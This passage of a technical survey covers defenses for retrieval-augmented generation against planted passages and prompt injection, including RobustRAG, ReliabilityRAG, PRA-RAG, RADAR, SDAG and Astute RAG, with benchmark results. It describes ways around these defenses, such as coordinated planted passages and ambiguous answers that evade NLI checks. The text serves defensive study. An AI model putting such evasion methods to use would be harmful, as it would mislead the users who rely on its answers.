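Long answers need a different setting, because many words in a biography don't depend on the documents. The model can often supply the next "was" or "in" from the sentence so far, so falling back on the unaided token does little harm. Xiang and colleagues used η = 1 to preserve quality and η = 4 for stronger protection. Setting η to 4 ensures that the proof can track all the possible tokens for any budget up to four. The final score can still be low if the unaided tokens produce a poor biography.

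With η at 1 and one planted passage, the attacker gets a choice whenever the gap is 2 or less. Ten such points could produce 1,024 different answers. In some experiments, when there were too many answers to score, Xiang and colleagues checked a random sample of 100. The results for biographies at this setting are therefore estimates rather than proofs.

### Larger groups and edited passages

Reading passages one at a time can make answers worse, because the model can't use one passage to make sense of another. Reading them in groups reduces this problem but gives the attacker more influence. Ten passages in groups of three make four groups, so one planted passage corrupts a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth. For Mistral-7B with decoding aggregation on RealtimeQA, groups of three removed a seven-point loss in accuracy on clean questions, but certified accuracy fell.

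Larger groups also complicate the proof, because a planted passage changes which honest passages are grouped together. If six passages are grouped in pairs, a planted passage ranked first is paired with the top-ranked honest passage, and the second and third honest passages are paired with each other. If the planted passage ranks third, the first and second honest passages are paired. The certification procedure has to check every position and take the worst result.

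An insider may be able to edit honest documents as well as add new ones. This is a stronger attack, because the attacker can then remove the most useful passage and not just the lowest-ranked one. RobustRAG can run unchanged, but the proof has to consider the loss of any passage. With Mistral-7B and one corrupted passage, the certified accuracy was:

| | Passage added | Passage edited |
|---|---|---|
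| RealtimeQA, multiple choice: voting | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers: keywords | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers: decoding | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions: keywords | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions: decoding | 29% | 13% |

### Results with one planted passage

The main tests used 100 questions from each question-answering benchmark and 50 biographies. Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten passages per question with Google Search and allowed the attacker one planted passage. They put that passage directly into the top ten, so the tests assumed the retrieval condition was met. All three language models date from 2023, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how well a current model would answer. The proofs apply to any model with repeatable output, but certified accuracy would have to be measured again for each new model.

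On multiple-choice questions, voting reached a certified accuracy of 71% with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama-2-7B. It cost very little, as Llama-2-7B answered 78% of clean questions correctly with the defense and 79% without it. Short answers were harder to protect:

| | RealtimeQA: no attack | RealtimeQA: certified | Natural Questions: no attack | Natural Questions: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
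| Mistral-7B, no retrieval | 8% | – | 30% | – |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary RAG | 69% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, keywords | 71% | 38% | 61% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, decoding | 62% | 37% | 62% | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B, no retrieval | 2% | – | 10% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary RAG | 61% | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | 64% | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B, decoding | 61% | 31% | 53% | 36% |

Planted documents cannot affect a model that reads no documents, so in the rows without retrieval, ordinary accuracy is also certified accuracy. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B answered 30% of questions correctly without retrieval, slightly more than the 26% and 29% that RobustRAG could certify. When there was no attack, however, RobustRAG's accuracy was much higher, at 61% or 62%. On RealtimeQA, where the model knew few of the answers, RobustRAG's certified accuracy was far higher than the model's accuracy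 without retrieval.

The results for biographies were similar. GPT-3.5 scored them from 0 to 100 by comparing them with references that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia. With decoding aggregation and η at 4, Mistral-7B had a certified score of 51.2, lower than the 59.4 it scored without retrieval. Llama-2-7B, which knew less about the people, had a certified score of 41.6, compared with 19.6 without retrieval. When there was no attack, the defense lowered Mistral-7B's score from 78.4 to 63.4.

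#### Attacks on the system

Xiang and colleagues also ran two existing attacks, PoisonedRAG and a prompt injection attack. For the question-answering tests, they repeated the malicious content ten times in the planted passage. Neither attack succeeded more than 15% of the time against RobustRAG in any test. On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, PoisonedRAG succeeded 80% of the time against ordinary RAG, 15% against keyword aggregation and 11% against decoding aggregation. Accuracy under attack was 16% with ordinary RAG and 72% with keyword aggregation, which was about the same as keyword aggregation's accuracy with no attack.

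Certified accuracy in that last case was only 38%. The system answered about another third of the questions correctly under this attack, but a better attack might succeed on those. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is therefore between 38% and 72%.

Certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages grows. For multiple-choice questions with ten retrieved passages, it was above 50% when three were planted and zero when five were. Retrieving more passages raised certified accuracy, but the gains were smaller beyond ten because lower-ranked passages added little new information.

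#### Running time

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as ordinary RAG with Mistral-7B on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. Each call processes only one passage, so the total time doesn't increase tenfold. The largest slowdown came from keyword aggregation with four worked examples in the prompt, which took 1.68 seconds instead of 0.46 because the model processed the examples again for each passage. The smallest came from decoding aggregation with one example, which took 0.51 seconds instead of 0.44.

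Decoding aggregation was impractical with GPT-3.5-turbo because each new token needed a separate API call that processed all the earlier text again. A local model can reuse its earlier calculations as it adds each token.

### The guarantee depends on retrieval

When a question is certified and only k' passages are planted, an adaptive attacker gains nothing by rewording them. The attacker would therefore try to get more than k' planted passages retrieved. RobustRAG doesn't prevent this, and its operator has to assume the limit of k' holds because they can't enforce it.

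The assumption is often false for attacks that target one question. For example, nearly all of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions reached the top five. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested a voting version of RobustRAG in this situation, planting three passages for each of 1,000 Natural Questions queries, retrieving five, and repeating the test four times. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases. All three did in 52.9%, and in those cases a tiny fraction of the corpus made up most of what the model read.

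Among the cases with at least one planted passage in the top five, the attack succeeded 51% of the time with voting and 58% without it. The number of planted passages made a large difference:

| Planted passages in the top five | Attack success with voting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 59% |

Li and colleagues point out that none of this contradicts the certificates. If one of five passages is planted, the correct answer needs a lead of two among the four honest passages. If two are planted, all three honest passages must give the correct answer. If three are planted, no guarantee is possible. Two planted passages are a minority, but both support the same answer, while the honest passages may give different answers or none.

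Questions for which the system retrieves more planted passages may also be harder in other ways. To check this, Li and colleagues kept the question and the honest passages fixed and varied only the number of planted ones. Against ordinary RAG, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with one planted passage, 54% with two and 58% with three. Voting seems to cut the attack's success rate by about half when there is one planted passage and to have almost no effect when there are two or three, though this comparison is rough because the sets of cases aren't identical.

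Voting helped somewhat more when the planted passages were harder to retrieve. In the main test, Li and colleagues added the passages directly to a short list of candidates, which the retriever then ranked. In another test, they put the passages in the corpus, where a keyword search had to find them first. All three planted passages then reached the top five in 19.9% of cases instead of 52.9%, and voting lowered attack success from 51% to 42%. A defense that keeps out only some planted passages can therefore make a generation-stage guarantee apply to more questions.

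Xiang and colleagues recommend using retrieval defenses to reduce the number of planted passages before RobustRAG reads them. A filter that looks for groups of similar passages seems well suited to this role. Li and colleagues' own filter, CoordGuard, works this way. The attack succeeded against it 21% of the time with one planted passage, the case where voting is strongest, but only 7% with two and 8% with three. However, CoordGuard also removes honest passages, and its strictest setting lowered accuracy on clean questions from 33% to 19%.

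Retrieving more passages can also keep planted ones in the minority. Five planted passages are all of the top five but only a quarter of the top twenty. The attacker can respond by planting more, though. For each extra passage retrieved, the attacker has to plant one more text, while the defender has to make another model call on every question. Later methods with other guarantees also depend on the number of planted texts. *PRA-RAG* (2026), for example, requires it to stay below a threshold.

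Xiang and colleagues argue that even a human would be unable to answer if most of the passages were corrupted. This is reasonable if all the sources look equally trustworthy. But a person might prefer one official document to three anonymous web pages, while RobustRAG counts every passage equally.

When every passage that reaches the model is planted, no way of combining the answers can help. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of keyword aggregation with Llama-3-8B and five retrieved passages. When they planted five passages per question on HotpotQA, all five retrieved passages were planted ones. The attacker's target answer appeared in 96 of 100 replies without the defense and 91 with it. On Natural Questions, the figures were 92 and 82.

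### Questions with few honest sources

Even within the budget, RobustRAG needs several honest passages that each contain the answer. With one planted passage, a vote can be certified only if the correct answer has at least two honest votes, and keyword aggregation with its default settings needs at least five honest replies of some kind.

Google Search often returns several pages that state the answer, because many websites repeat the same fact. A collection of company files or encyclopedia articles may state it only once. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia passages and found that voting lowered accuracy on clean Natural Questions queries from 33% to 22%. Xiang and colleagues used web pages from Google and found losses of less than five points on the same benchmark. The number of pages stating the answer probably explains part of the gap, though the two teams also used different models and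 ways of combining answers.

The problem is worse for multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document. For the question "In which city was the composer of the Mission: Impossible theme born?", one passage may say that Lalo Schifrin wrote the theme, and another that Schifrin was born in Buenos Aires. A model that reads either passage alone should reply "I don't know", unless it can fill in the missing fact from memory. A planted passage that says where the theme's composer was born may then be the only one that produces an answer.

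Both follow-up studies found no benefit on HotpotQA, which is made up of such questions. In Dahal and Xiong's tests with one planted passage, keyword aggregation prevented the target answer from appearing in 15 replies but introduced it in 15 others, so the total stayed at 60 in 100. On Natural Questions, the total fell from 64 to 42. The number of replies that endorsed the false answer followed a similar pattern, going from 35 to 34 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 20 on Natural Questions. In Li and colleagues' HotpotQA test, which planted three passages, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with voting and 74% without it.

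Li and colleagues repeated their Natural Questions test with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, and got figures close to those for the older Qwen2.5-7B. With the newer model, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with voting and 53% without it.

Larger groups could help with multi-hop questions if the right passages fell in the same group. For future work, Xiang and colleagues suggest instead splitting the question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each. The system would first ask who wrote the theme and then where that person was born. Each step would need its own guarantee, since a false answer to the first question would make the second search look for the wrong person. The best certified accuracy on Natural Questions with the open models was 36%. If each of two steps matched that and the steps were independent, both would be certified for only about 13% of questions.

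## Later methods that limit the influence of a few passages

RobustRAG's guarantee lowers accuracy on long answers and requires extra model calls. Later methods also limit what a few planted passages can do, but are designed to lose less accuracy or use less computation. They differ in what they limit, how many planted passages they allow for, and whether anyone has proved that the limit holds.

### The largest set without contradictions

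Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, kept RobustRAG's separate answers but used them only to decide which passages to trust. The model then reads the trusted passages in full:

1. The model answers the question from each passage separately. The system drops any passage for which the reply is "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, trained to classify two statements as agreeing, contradictory or neutral, compares every pair of answers.
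3. The system builds a graph with one point per passage. It joins two points if the NLI model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that their answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no line between any two of them, called a maximum independent set. If several sets tie, it takes the one with the higher-ranked passages.
5. The model answers the question again from the passages in that set.

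Suppose passages 1, 2 and 4 name Lalo Schifrin as the composer of the Mission: Impossible theme, and planted passages 3 and 5 name John Williams. The largest set without contradictions is {1, 2, 4}. If passage 4 gave no answer, {1, 2} and {3, 5} would tie, and the system would choose {1, 2} because passage 1 ranks highest. If a planted passage ranked highest instead, the system would choose the planted set.

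Twenty passages form about a million possible sets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds. Generating the separate answers takes most of the extra time. With Mistral-7B and ten passages, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages, one of them a planted passage containing a false claim. Each cell gives accuracy with no attack, then with the planted passage ranked first, then with it ranked tenth. For biographies, the figures are scores out of 100.

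| | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% / 45% / 55% | 67% / 59% / 64% | 81 / 75 / 73 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% / 67% / 68% | 60% / 58% / 59% | 61 / 61 / 65 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% / 70% / 76% | 66% / 64% / 66% | 80 / 79 / 80 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy on clean questions. Its gain over RobustRAG was largest for biographies, where a list of keywords leaves out most of the content.

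The contradiction check may contribute less to the defense than its place in the design suggests. In a test with prompt injection, Shen and colleagues reversed each NLI verdict with a probability of 0.5, which makes the verdicts random. Mistral-7B still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly when the planted passage ranked tenth, compared with 60% with a working check and 12% with no defense. Even a graph built from random verdicts leaves the model with fewer passages and breaks ties in favour of high ranks, which alone will often exclude a single low-ranked passage.

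The preference for high ranks comes from web search. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker will find it harder to reach first place than tenth because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Embedding retrievers don't have that history of defending against attackers. In their tests, Shen and colleagues reordered Google's results by relevance with a reranker, because many of the snippets were cut off, and then put the planted passage at a rank they chose.

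#### What the proof covers

ReliabilityRAG proves an upper bound on the probability that the selected set contains any planted passage. This bound differs from certified accuracy, because a set with no planted passages can still lead to a wrong answer.

If the NLI model never makes a mistake and fewer than half the passages are planted, the largest set without contradictions is exactly the honest passages. Honest passages never contradict one another, so all k − k' of them form such a set. Any such set that includes a planted passage can't include an honest one, so it has at most k' members.

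The main theorem allows for mistakes but lowers the budget to one fifth of the passages. Let m be the number of honest passages. The NLI model may wrongly report a contradiction between two honest passages with a probability ε₁, and may miss one between an honest and a planted passage with a probability ε₂. The theorem requires

ε₁ < μ/m  and  ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e is about 2.718, δ is a small constant, and μ, which lies between 0 and ½, is the share of honest passages that false alarms may knock out of the set. The probability of selecting a planted passage then shrinks exponentially as k grows.

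For 20 passages, four of them planted, and a μ of ¼, the theorem requires the NLI model to raise false alarms on at most 1.6% of honest pairs and miss at most about 25% of real contradictions. Even then the guarantee is weak, because one of the two failure probabilities in the proof is bounded only by exp(−μ(m − 1)/6), which is 54% here. Lowering that bound to 1% would take more than a hundred honest passages, far too many for the exact search, and a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%. The theorem describes a trend in large collections and guarantees little for ten passages.

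Shen and colleagues simulated small cases, generating 5,000 random graphs for each setting. They assumed false alarms on 5% of honest pairs and misses on 20% or 40% of other pairs. The probability of selecting a planted passage stayed near zero with up to about three planted passages out of ten, or seven out of twenty.

Both the proof and the simulations require every passage counted in k to address the question. On Natural Questions, only 31% of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer word for word. If the system drops most of the others, three honest passages out of ten might remain, and one planted passage would then exceed the theorem's limit of one fifth.

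### Sampling from a long list

Checking every possible set is impractical with 50 or 100 passages, so for longer lists Shen and colleagues draw small samples. In each of 20 rounds, the system picks two passages at random, favouring higher-ranked ones, and the model answers from that pair. The system then applies the contradiction graph to the 20 answers instead of the individual passages.

Each passage's weight is 0.9 times that of the passage above it. The corruption budget is therefore a share of the total weight, η, instead of a number of passages. With 50 passages, the first has about 10% of the total weight, so an attacker who controls it uses more of the budget than one who controls the last 28.

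A sample of two contains no planted passage with probability (1 − η)², which is 0.81 when η is 0.1. Over 20 rounds, the probability that at least half the samples are clean is at least 97.86%, by a standard inequality. Shen and colleagues give this as the probability of a robust answer, but that holds only if the contradiction graph never fails when most samples are clean, which requires a perfect NLI model. The theorem for imperfect models requires at least four fifths of the samples to be clean. The expected share of 0.81 barely exceeds that, so by the same formula about 19,000 rounds are needed for the same probability.

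The measured protection depended heavily on the planted passage's rank. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a prompt injection attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked fiftieth. RobustRAG did better against the attack when the passage ranked first, because it gives every passage the same influence.

### An attack that avoids contradiction

ReliabilityRAG relies on harmful answers contradicting the honest ones. Shen and colleagues tested this assumption with an adaptive attack that aimed for an ambiguous answer that left room for the correct one. The NLI model rarely flagged such answers. They ran the attack against the sampling version with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA. Each cell below gives the figure for the ordinary attack, then the figure for the adaptive one.

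| Rank of planted passage | Planted passage selected | Accuracy, ReliabilityRAG | Accuracy, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% / 72% | 55% / 58% | 39% / 39% |
| 25 | 12% / 13% | 69% / 71% | 21% / 29% |
| 50 | 1% / 1% | 72% / 71% | 9% / 33% |

When the planted passage was in first place, the adaptive attack got through the filter more often, yet accuracy rose slightly. The model often chose a plain correct claim over an ambiguous one when it read them together. The last column supports this explanation, because the adaptive attack also did no more harm, and sometimes less, when there was no defense.

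This is encouraging, but it tests only one way of evading the check, on one small model. The attack also violates the proof's assumption that the NLI model's mistakes are independent from pair to pair, because an ambiguous answer escapes detection against all the honest answers for the same reason. Even the ordinary attack was selected for 61% of questions when the planted passage ranked first, where it starts with about a tenth of the weight. Its share grows once the system drops irrelevant passages, so the reassuring example with an η of 0.1 may seldom apply to an attacker at the top of the list.

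### A bound on the shift in meaning

*PRA-RAG* works on embeddings rather than separate answers. By default, it retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the embeddings of each group's passages into one long vector and measures the angle between each pair of vectors. For each group, it finds the smallest angle within which more than half of all the groups lie, and it selects the group for which this angle is smallest. It then averages the embeddings of the three selected passages, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and the model answers from the average.

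The idea is that a few planted passages can spoil only a minority of the groups. For groups of n passages and ε planted ones, the method requires

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

With eight passages and groups of three, one planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, a majority, while two planted passages leave only 20 clean. The default budget is therefore one planted passage. With twelve passages, the budget is two for groups of three and one for groups of five. Some of the tests exceed the budget. For example, with 20 passages, four of them planted, 560 of the 1,140 groups of three are clean, just under half.

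*PRA-RAG* proves a bound on how far an attack can move the selected group's vector. The angle between the selections with and without the attack is at most 3R̂, where R̂ is the radius around the original selection that still contains a majority after the attack. This bound covers only the model's input, whereas RobustRAG's certificate covers the reply itself. Nothing limits how much the reply changes when the input moves by a given angle, so PRA-RAG's bound doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct or even that it stays the same.

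The bounds are also loose. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average bound was about 70 degrees (1.23 radians). For Vicuna-7B on HotpotQA, it was 107 degrees, which is wider than the 90 degrees at which two embeddings have a cosine similarity of zero. The attack success rate there was still 0%, so the bound can't explain the protection.

Concluding that the selected group is clean also requires the assumption that groups with a planted passage lie measurably farther from the centre than most clean groups. According to the main text, the method doesn't assume such strict separation, but an appendix describes the separation as necessary. Earlier measurements on MS-MARCO suggest that the assumption won't always hold, because planted passages were closer to honest ones than honest ones were to each other.

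With one planted passage in eight, the defense cut PoisonedRAG's success against Mistral-7B on Natural Questions from 46% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 26% to 62%. On HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 3% of the time, but accuracy was only 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. With GPT-5-mini, the most recent model tested, attacks succeeded 4% of the time on Natural Questions and 9% on HotpotQA. Outside developers can't feed embeddings into that model, so Llama-3-8B first turned the averaged embedding back into text. All four attacks tested came from earlier papers, and none targeted the defense's selection of groups.

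*PRA-RAG* took 6 seconds to answer a question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. With 16 passages, the time rose to 68 seconds, so for larger sets the method compares only 200 randomly chosen groups, which cut the time to 11 seconds. The proof for this shortcut shows only that the radius found from a sample is probably no larger than the true one, so a bound calculated from the sample may be too small. Sampled and full results matched in the tests, but the proof does not guarantee this.

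### Minimum cuts and facts that change

*RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, ICML 2026) also starts from separate answers and an NLI model. ReliabilityRAG treats each pair of answers as either contradictory or not, while RADAR keeps the NLI model's probabilities and looks for the way to divide the passages into a group to keep and a group to drop that has the lowest penalty.

Three kinds of number set the price. Sᵢ is the cost of dropping passage i, and it is high if the passage ranks well and its answer agrees with other well-supported answers. Fᵢ is the cost of keeping the passage, and it is high if its answer contradicts well-supported ones. Mᵢⱼ measures how strongly answers i and j support each other, and the system pays it when it keeps one and drops the other. The total is

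Σ(dropped) Sᵢ + Σ(kept) Fᵢ + Σ(i kept, j dropped) Mᵢⱼ

Suppose the top-ranked passage is planted and gives the answer as Williams, while the other two passages give Schifrin. If each contradiction scores 0.9 and the Williams answer gets no support, the penalty is 0 for dropping only the planted passage, 0.9 for keeping all three, and 0.88 for dropping all three. With two planted passages and one honest one, the same formula would drop the honest one.

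This problem can be drawn as a network with one terminal for "keep" and another for "drop". Solving it then means finding the minimum cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal separates the terminals. Known algorithms do this exactly, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of passages, so RADAR can handle 50 passages without sampling. But the exact solution is only the best division by RADAR's own scoring. Chen and colleagues don't prove that it excludes planted passages, and they state no corruption budget. The evidence for RADAR's protection is experimental, and the protection depends on honest passages forming the largest group that agrees on an answer.

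The faster algorithm also saves little time. With 50 passages, the whole process took 87 seconds. Generating the separate answers took nearly all of that, and finding the cut took 0.0025 seconds. ReliabilityRAG took 43 seconds because it asks the model for only 20 answers.

#### The memory node

Defense is harder when a system answers the same question every year and the correct answer can change, as with "Who is the President of the United States?" New passages that contradict last year's answer may be planted or may report a real change. A system that gives too much weight to its old answer will reject correct updates, but one that ignores the old answer gives an attacker a new chance each time the question is asked.

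RADAR adds the previous answer to the network as if it were another passage. Let π be the support the answer had last time and L the average support it gets from the new passages. The cost of dropping it is

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

When π is 0.8 and L is 0.3, the penalty for dropping the old answer is 0.63, so the old answer stays strong even when new support for it is fairly weak. If L falls to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.31. A matching formula uses contradictions to set the penalty for keeping the old answer. The system stores about one kilobyte per question instead of all the old web pages.

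Chen and colleagues tested this on 500 questions with web pages from several years. More than three quarters of the questions had an answer that changed at least once. The other methods received all the earlier pages along with the new ones. DeepSeek wrote the answers from 50 passages, with one planted passage in first place:

| | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
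| Ordinary RAG | 71% | 26% | 53% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 45% | 34% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 71% | 54% | 28% |
| RADAR | 74% | 64% | 18% |

Old pages reduce accuracy when the facts have changed. In a second comparison, the other methods received only their previous answer. With no attack, InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the passages support an answer, reached 83% accuracy, above RADAR's 74%. When the first passage contained a prompt injection, InstructRAG's accuracy fell to 57%, while RADAR's was 64%.

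The memory's contribution is also uncertain. Without it, RADAR's accuracy on clean questions was only 54%, a surprisingly large gap given how often the old answers to these questions are wrong. The version with memory also writes its final answer from the short separate answers instead of the full pages, which may explain part of the difference.

In one failure, RADAR's memory prolonged an error. For a question about a FIFA title, the search found only one useful page for 2015, and an attack that replaced this page made RADAR give the false answer. The next year's search also found only one useful page, and RADAR discarded that page's correct answer and kept the old false one. (The question asks about the men's World Cup, but the recorded answers, Barcelona and Real Madrid, won the Club World Cup.) RADAR also failed without any planted text. Two people shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, but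 many pages led to answers that named only Maria Ressa, and these outweighed the complete answer.

Chen and colleagues repeated ReliabilityRAG's adaptive attack against RADAR's static version on RealtimeQA. With the planted passage ranked first of 50, attack success rose from 5% to 8% and accuracy stayed at 72%. This attack targets the NLI check. They did not test attacks on the memory, such as planting an answer in a quiet year so that it would survive into the next.

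### Blocking attention between passages

Answering from each passage separately takes many model calls. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents Sparse Document Attention RAG (SDAG), which isolates the passages from one another in a single call.

A language model builds an internal representation of each token by drawing on earlier tokens, a process called attention. In an ordinary prompt, the tokens of the third passage draw on the first two passages as well. SDAG changes the mask, the table that sets which tokens can draw on which. A token may use an earlier one only if

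- the earlier token belongs to the instructions,
- both tokens belong to the same passage, or
- the later token belongs to the question or the answer.

The model therefore processes each passage as if the others weren't there, and combines them only when it reaches the question. Attention between passages is exactly zero, whatever the attacker writes. But the answer still draws on every passage at once, with no limit on how much weight any one passage can have, so SDAG guarantees nothing about the answer. It has no corruption budget, and the evidence for its protection is experimental.

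Dekel and colleagues focused on attacks with one planted passage, which they put directly among the retrieved ones. The table shows attack success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. RAGDefender is the filter that looks for groups of similar passages.

| | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passages, ordinary attention | 68% | 47% | 41% |
| 5 passages, RAGDefender | 70% | 43% | 33% |
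| 5 passages, SDAG | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| 10 passages, ordinary attention | 66% | 41% | 36% |
| 10 passages, RAGDefender | 25% | 22% | 18% |
| 10 passages, SDAG | 28% | 11% | 10% |

With five passages, RAGDefender gave almost no protection on HotpotQA against a single planted passage. SDAG did much better, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 54% to 69%. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose only from 33% to 37% although attack success fell by 24 points, so many of the false answers were replaced by other wrong answers. SDAG also helped with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where attack success on Natural Questions with five passages fell from 39% to 18%.

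The reason it works is less clear. Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a planted passage distort the model's representation of honest ones. That cannot explain the gain in these tests, because the planted passage came last, just before the question, and tokens can attend only to earlier text. The gain must have come from preventing the planted passage from attending to the honest text before it, or from some other effect of the new mask. Results were similar when the planted passage came first or at a random position.

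SDAG is weaker against several planted passages. When two of five passages were planted on HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 63% of the time with SDAG, compared with 77% under ordinary attention and 32% with RAGDefender. Since RAGDefender acts before the model reads anything, a system can use both defenses. Combining them reduced attack success to 28%.

Dekel and colleagues also tested SDAG against an attacker who could see the legitimate passages, or who could revise the planted one after seeing SDAG's answer. SDAG still had higher accuracy and lower attack success than ordinary attention. It lost accuracy on questions with no planted passage because models aren't trained with its attention mask, but a short round of fine-tuning recovered the lost accuracy. SDAG requires control of the attention mask, so operators can't use it with models available only through a commercial interface.

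### Keeping raw passages from the final model

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, go further and never show the retrieved text to the model that writes the answer. One model reads the passages and turns them into short structured claims. A second component, the auditor, scores each claim without seeing the original text:

R = I · (1 − S)

I measures how much the answer changes if the claim is left out, and S is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects a claim if R exceeds 0.65. A third component then checks whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question before the last model writes a reply.

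This design restricts the kind of text that reaches the final model, which removes persuasive wording and hidden instructions. It doesn't limit the effect of a false claim that passes the audit. A claim with an influence of 0.9 and a support of 0.1 scores 0.81 and fails, but if other planted documents raise its support to 0.5, it scores 0.45 and passes.

Across five datasets, mostly with one planted document per question, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for ordinary RAG and 14.3% for RobustRAG. These rates are measured, and the design has no proven guarantee. It refused to answer about 40% of clean questions, but its answers were more often right when it did reply, so it answered about 49% of all clean questions correctly, close to ordinary RAG's 53%. When Yu and colleagues planted several documents that supported one another, 70.3% of the attacks got past the auditor.

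## Detecting conflicts between sources and with the model's own knowledge

Defenses that look for agreement among passages fail when the planted ones agree with each other and outnumber the rest. Some systems also use the model's parametric knowledge, which an attacker can't change by adding a document. The model generates text from this knowledge, compares it with the retrieved passages, and tries to resolve any conflicts before answering.

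### Two kinds of conflict

Two passages conflict when they give incompatible answers, as when one credits Lalo Schifrin with the Mission: Impossible theme and another credits John Williams. At least one must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. A system has to decide on other grounds, such as how many passages agree, how recent they are, or how highly they rank (the tie-breaker in ReliabilityRAG's contradiction graph). An attacker can influence all of these, and there are often few honest passages to contradict the planted ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* examined 50 Natural Questions queries and found that, for most, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. If every retrieved passage is planted, the passages may not conflict at all.

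A passage can also conflict with the model's memory, even when every retrieved passage is planted. Again, the conflict shows only that one side is wrong, and the memory may be outdated or mistaken. The model may remember nothing about a private or obscure fact, and then its memory can't contradict a false passage.

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's own knowledge and retrieved passages are right in ordinary use. They collected 1,042 questions with ten Google Search passages each, without planting any documents, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer with and without the passages. For 19.2% of the questions, one answer was right and the other wrong. In these cases, the answer from memory was right 47.4% of the time and the answer based on passages 52.6%, so always trusting one source would have failed about half the time.

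Whether passages helped Claude also depended on the subject. On TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, Claude answered 82.0% correctly from memory and 76.7% with passages. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, it answered 29.8% correctly from memory and 36.0% with passages.

### Astute RAG

Wang and colleagues' defense, Astute RAG, puts memory and retrieved text side by side:

1. The model writes a short passage from memory that answers the question, or replies "I don't know" if it is unsure.
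2. The system adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each as coming from memory or from an external source.
3. The model groups passages that agree, keeps contradictory groups apart and discards irrelevant text.
4. It proposes an answer for each group, gives each a confidence score and picks the best-supported one.

By default, one model call performs the last two steps. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists five grounds for the final choice: the source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and the model's confidence. No formula combines them, so the result depends on how the model weighs them.

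In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model incorrectly wrote from memory that Zachary Levi plays Dave Seville in the *Alvin and the Chipmunks* films. One retrieved passage also mentioned Levi, but four named Jason Lee, and the model's final answer was Lee.

With Claude, Astute RAG answered 61.7% of all questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for ordinary RAG and 54.5% for the model alone. When only ordinary RAG or only the model alone had the right answer, Astute RAG chose it about 80% of the time. Much of the gain seems to come from adding the memory passage and removing irrelevant text. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, these two steps alone raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.9%, and the full method reached 59.2%.

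Other researchers (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *TrustRAG*) later tested Astute RAG against planted PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, using GPT-4o. With one planted passage, Astute RAG cut attack success from 39% to 6%. With five, it cut attack success from 80% to 24%, and accuracy was 76%, the same as GPT-4o's accuracy without any documents.

### When memory is right and when it is outdated

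Suppose a system using Astute RAG retrieves five passages for the question about the Mission: Impossible theme. One planted passage names Williams, one genuine passage names Schifrin, and the other three don't mention the composer. The model's answer from memory, which the attacker couldn't alter, is also Schifrin. This breaks the tie between the passages, giving the correct answer two sources against one.

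Suppose someone asks what Kazakhstan's capital is called. The city was called Nur-Sultan from March 2019 until September 2022, when the government restored its earlier name, Astana. A model whose training data ends in mid-2022 would answer Nur-Sultan without retrieval. The system retrieves three older pages that use that name, one news report on the change and one irrelevant page. The group supporting the wrong answer has four members, the three older pages and the model's own answer, while the group supporting the correct answer has only the news report.

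The wrong answer appears more often, is confirmed by other sources, and matches the model's memory. The model can answer correctly only if it takes the report's date into account and treats the other sources, including its own memory, as out of date. People add retrieval largely for cases like this one. A defense that rejects whatever contradicts the model's memory would block the news about Astana along with the Williams passage.

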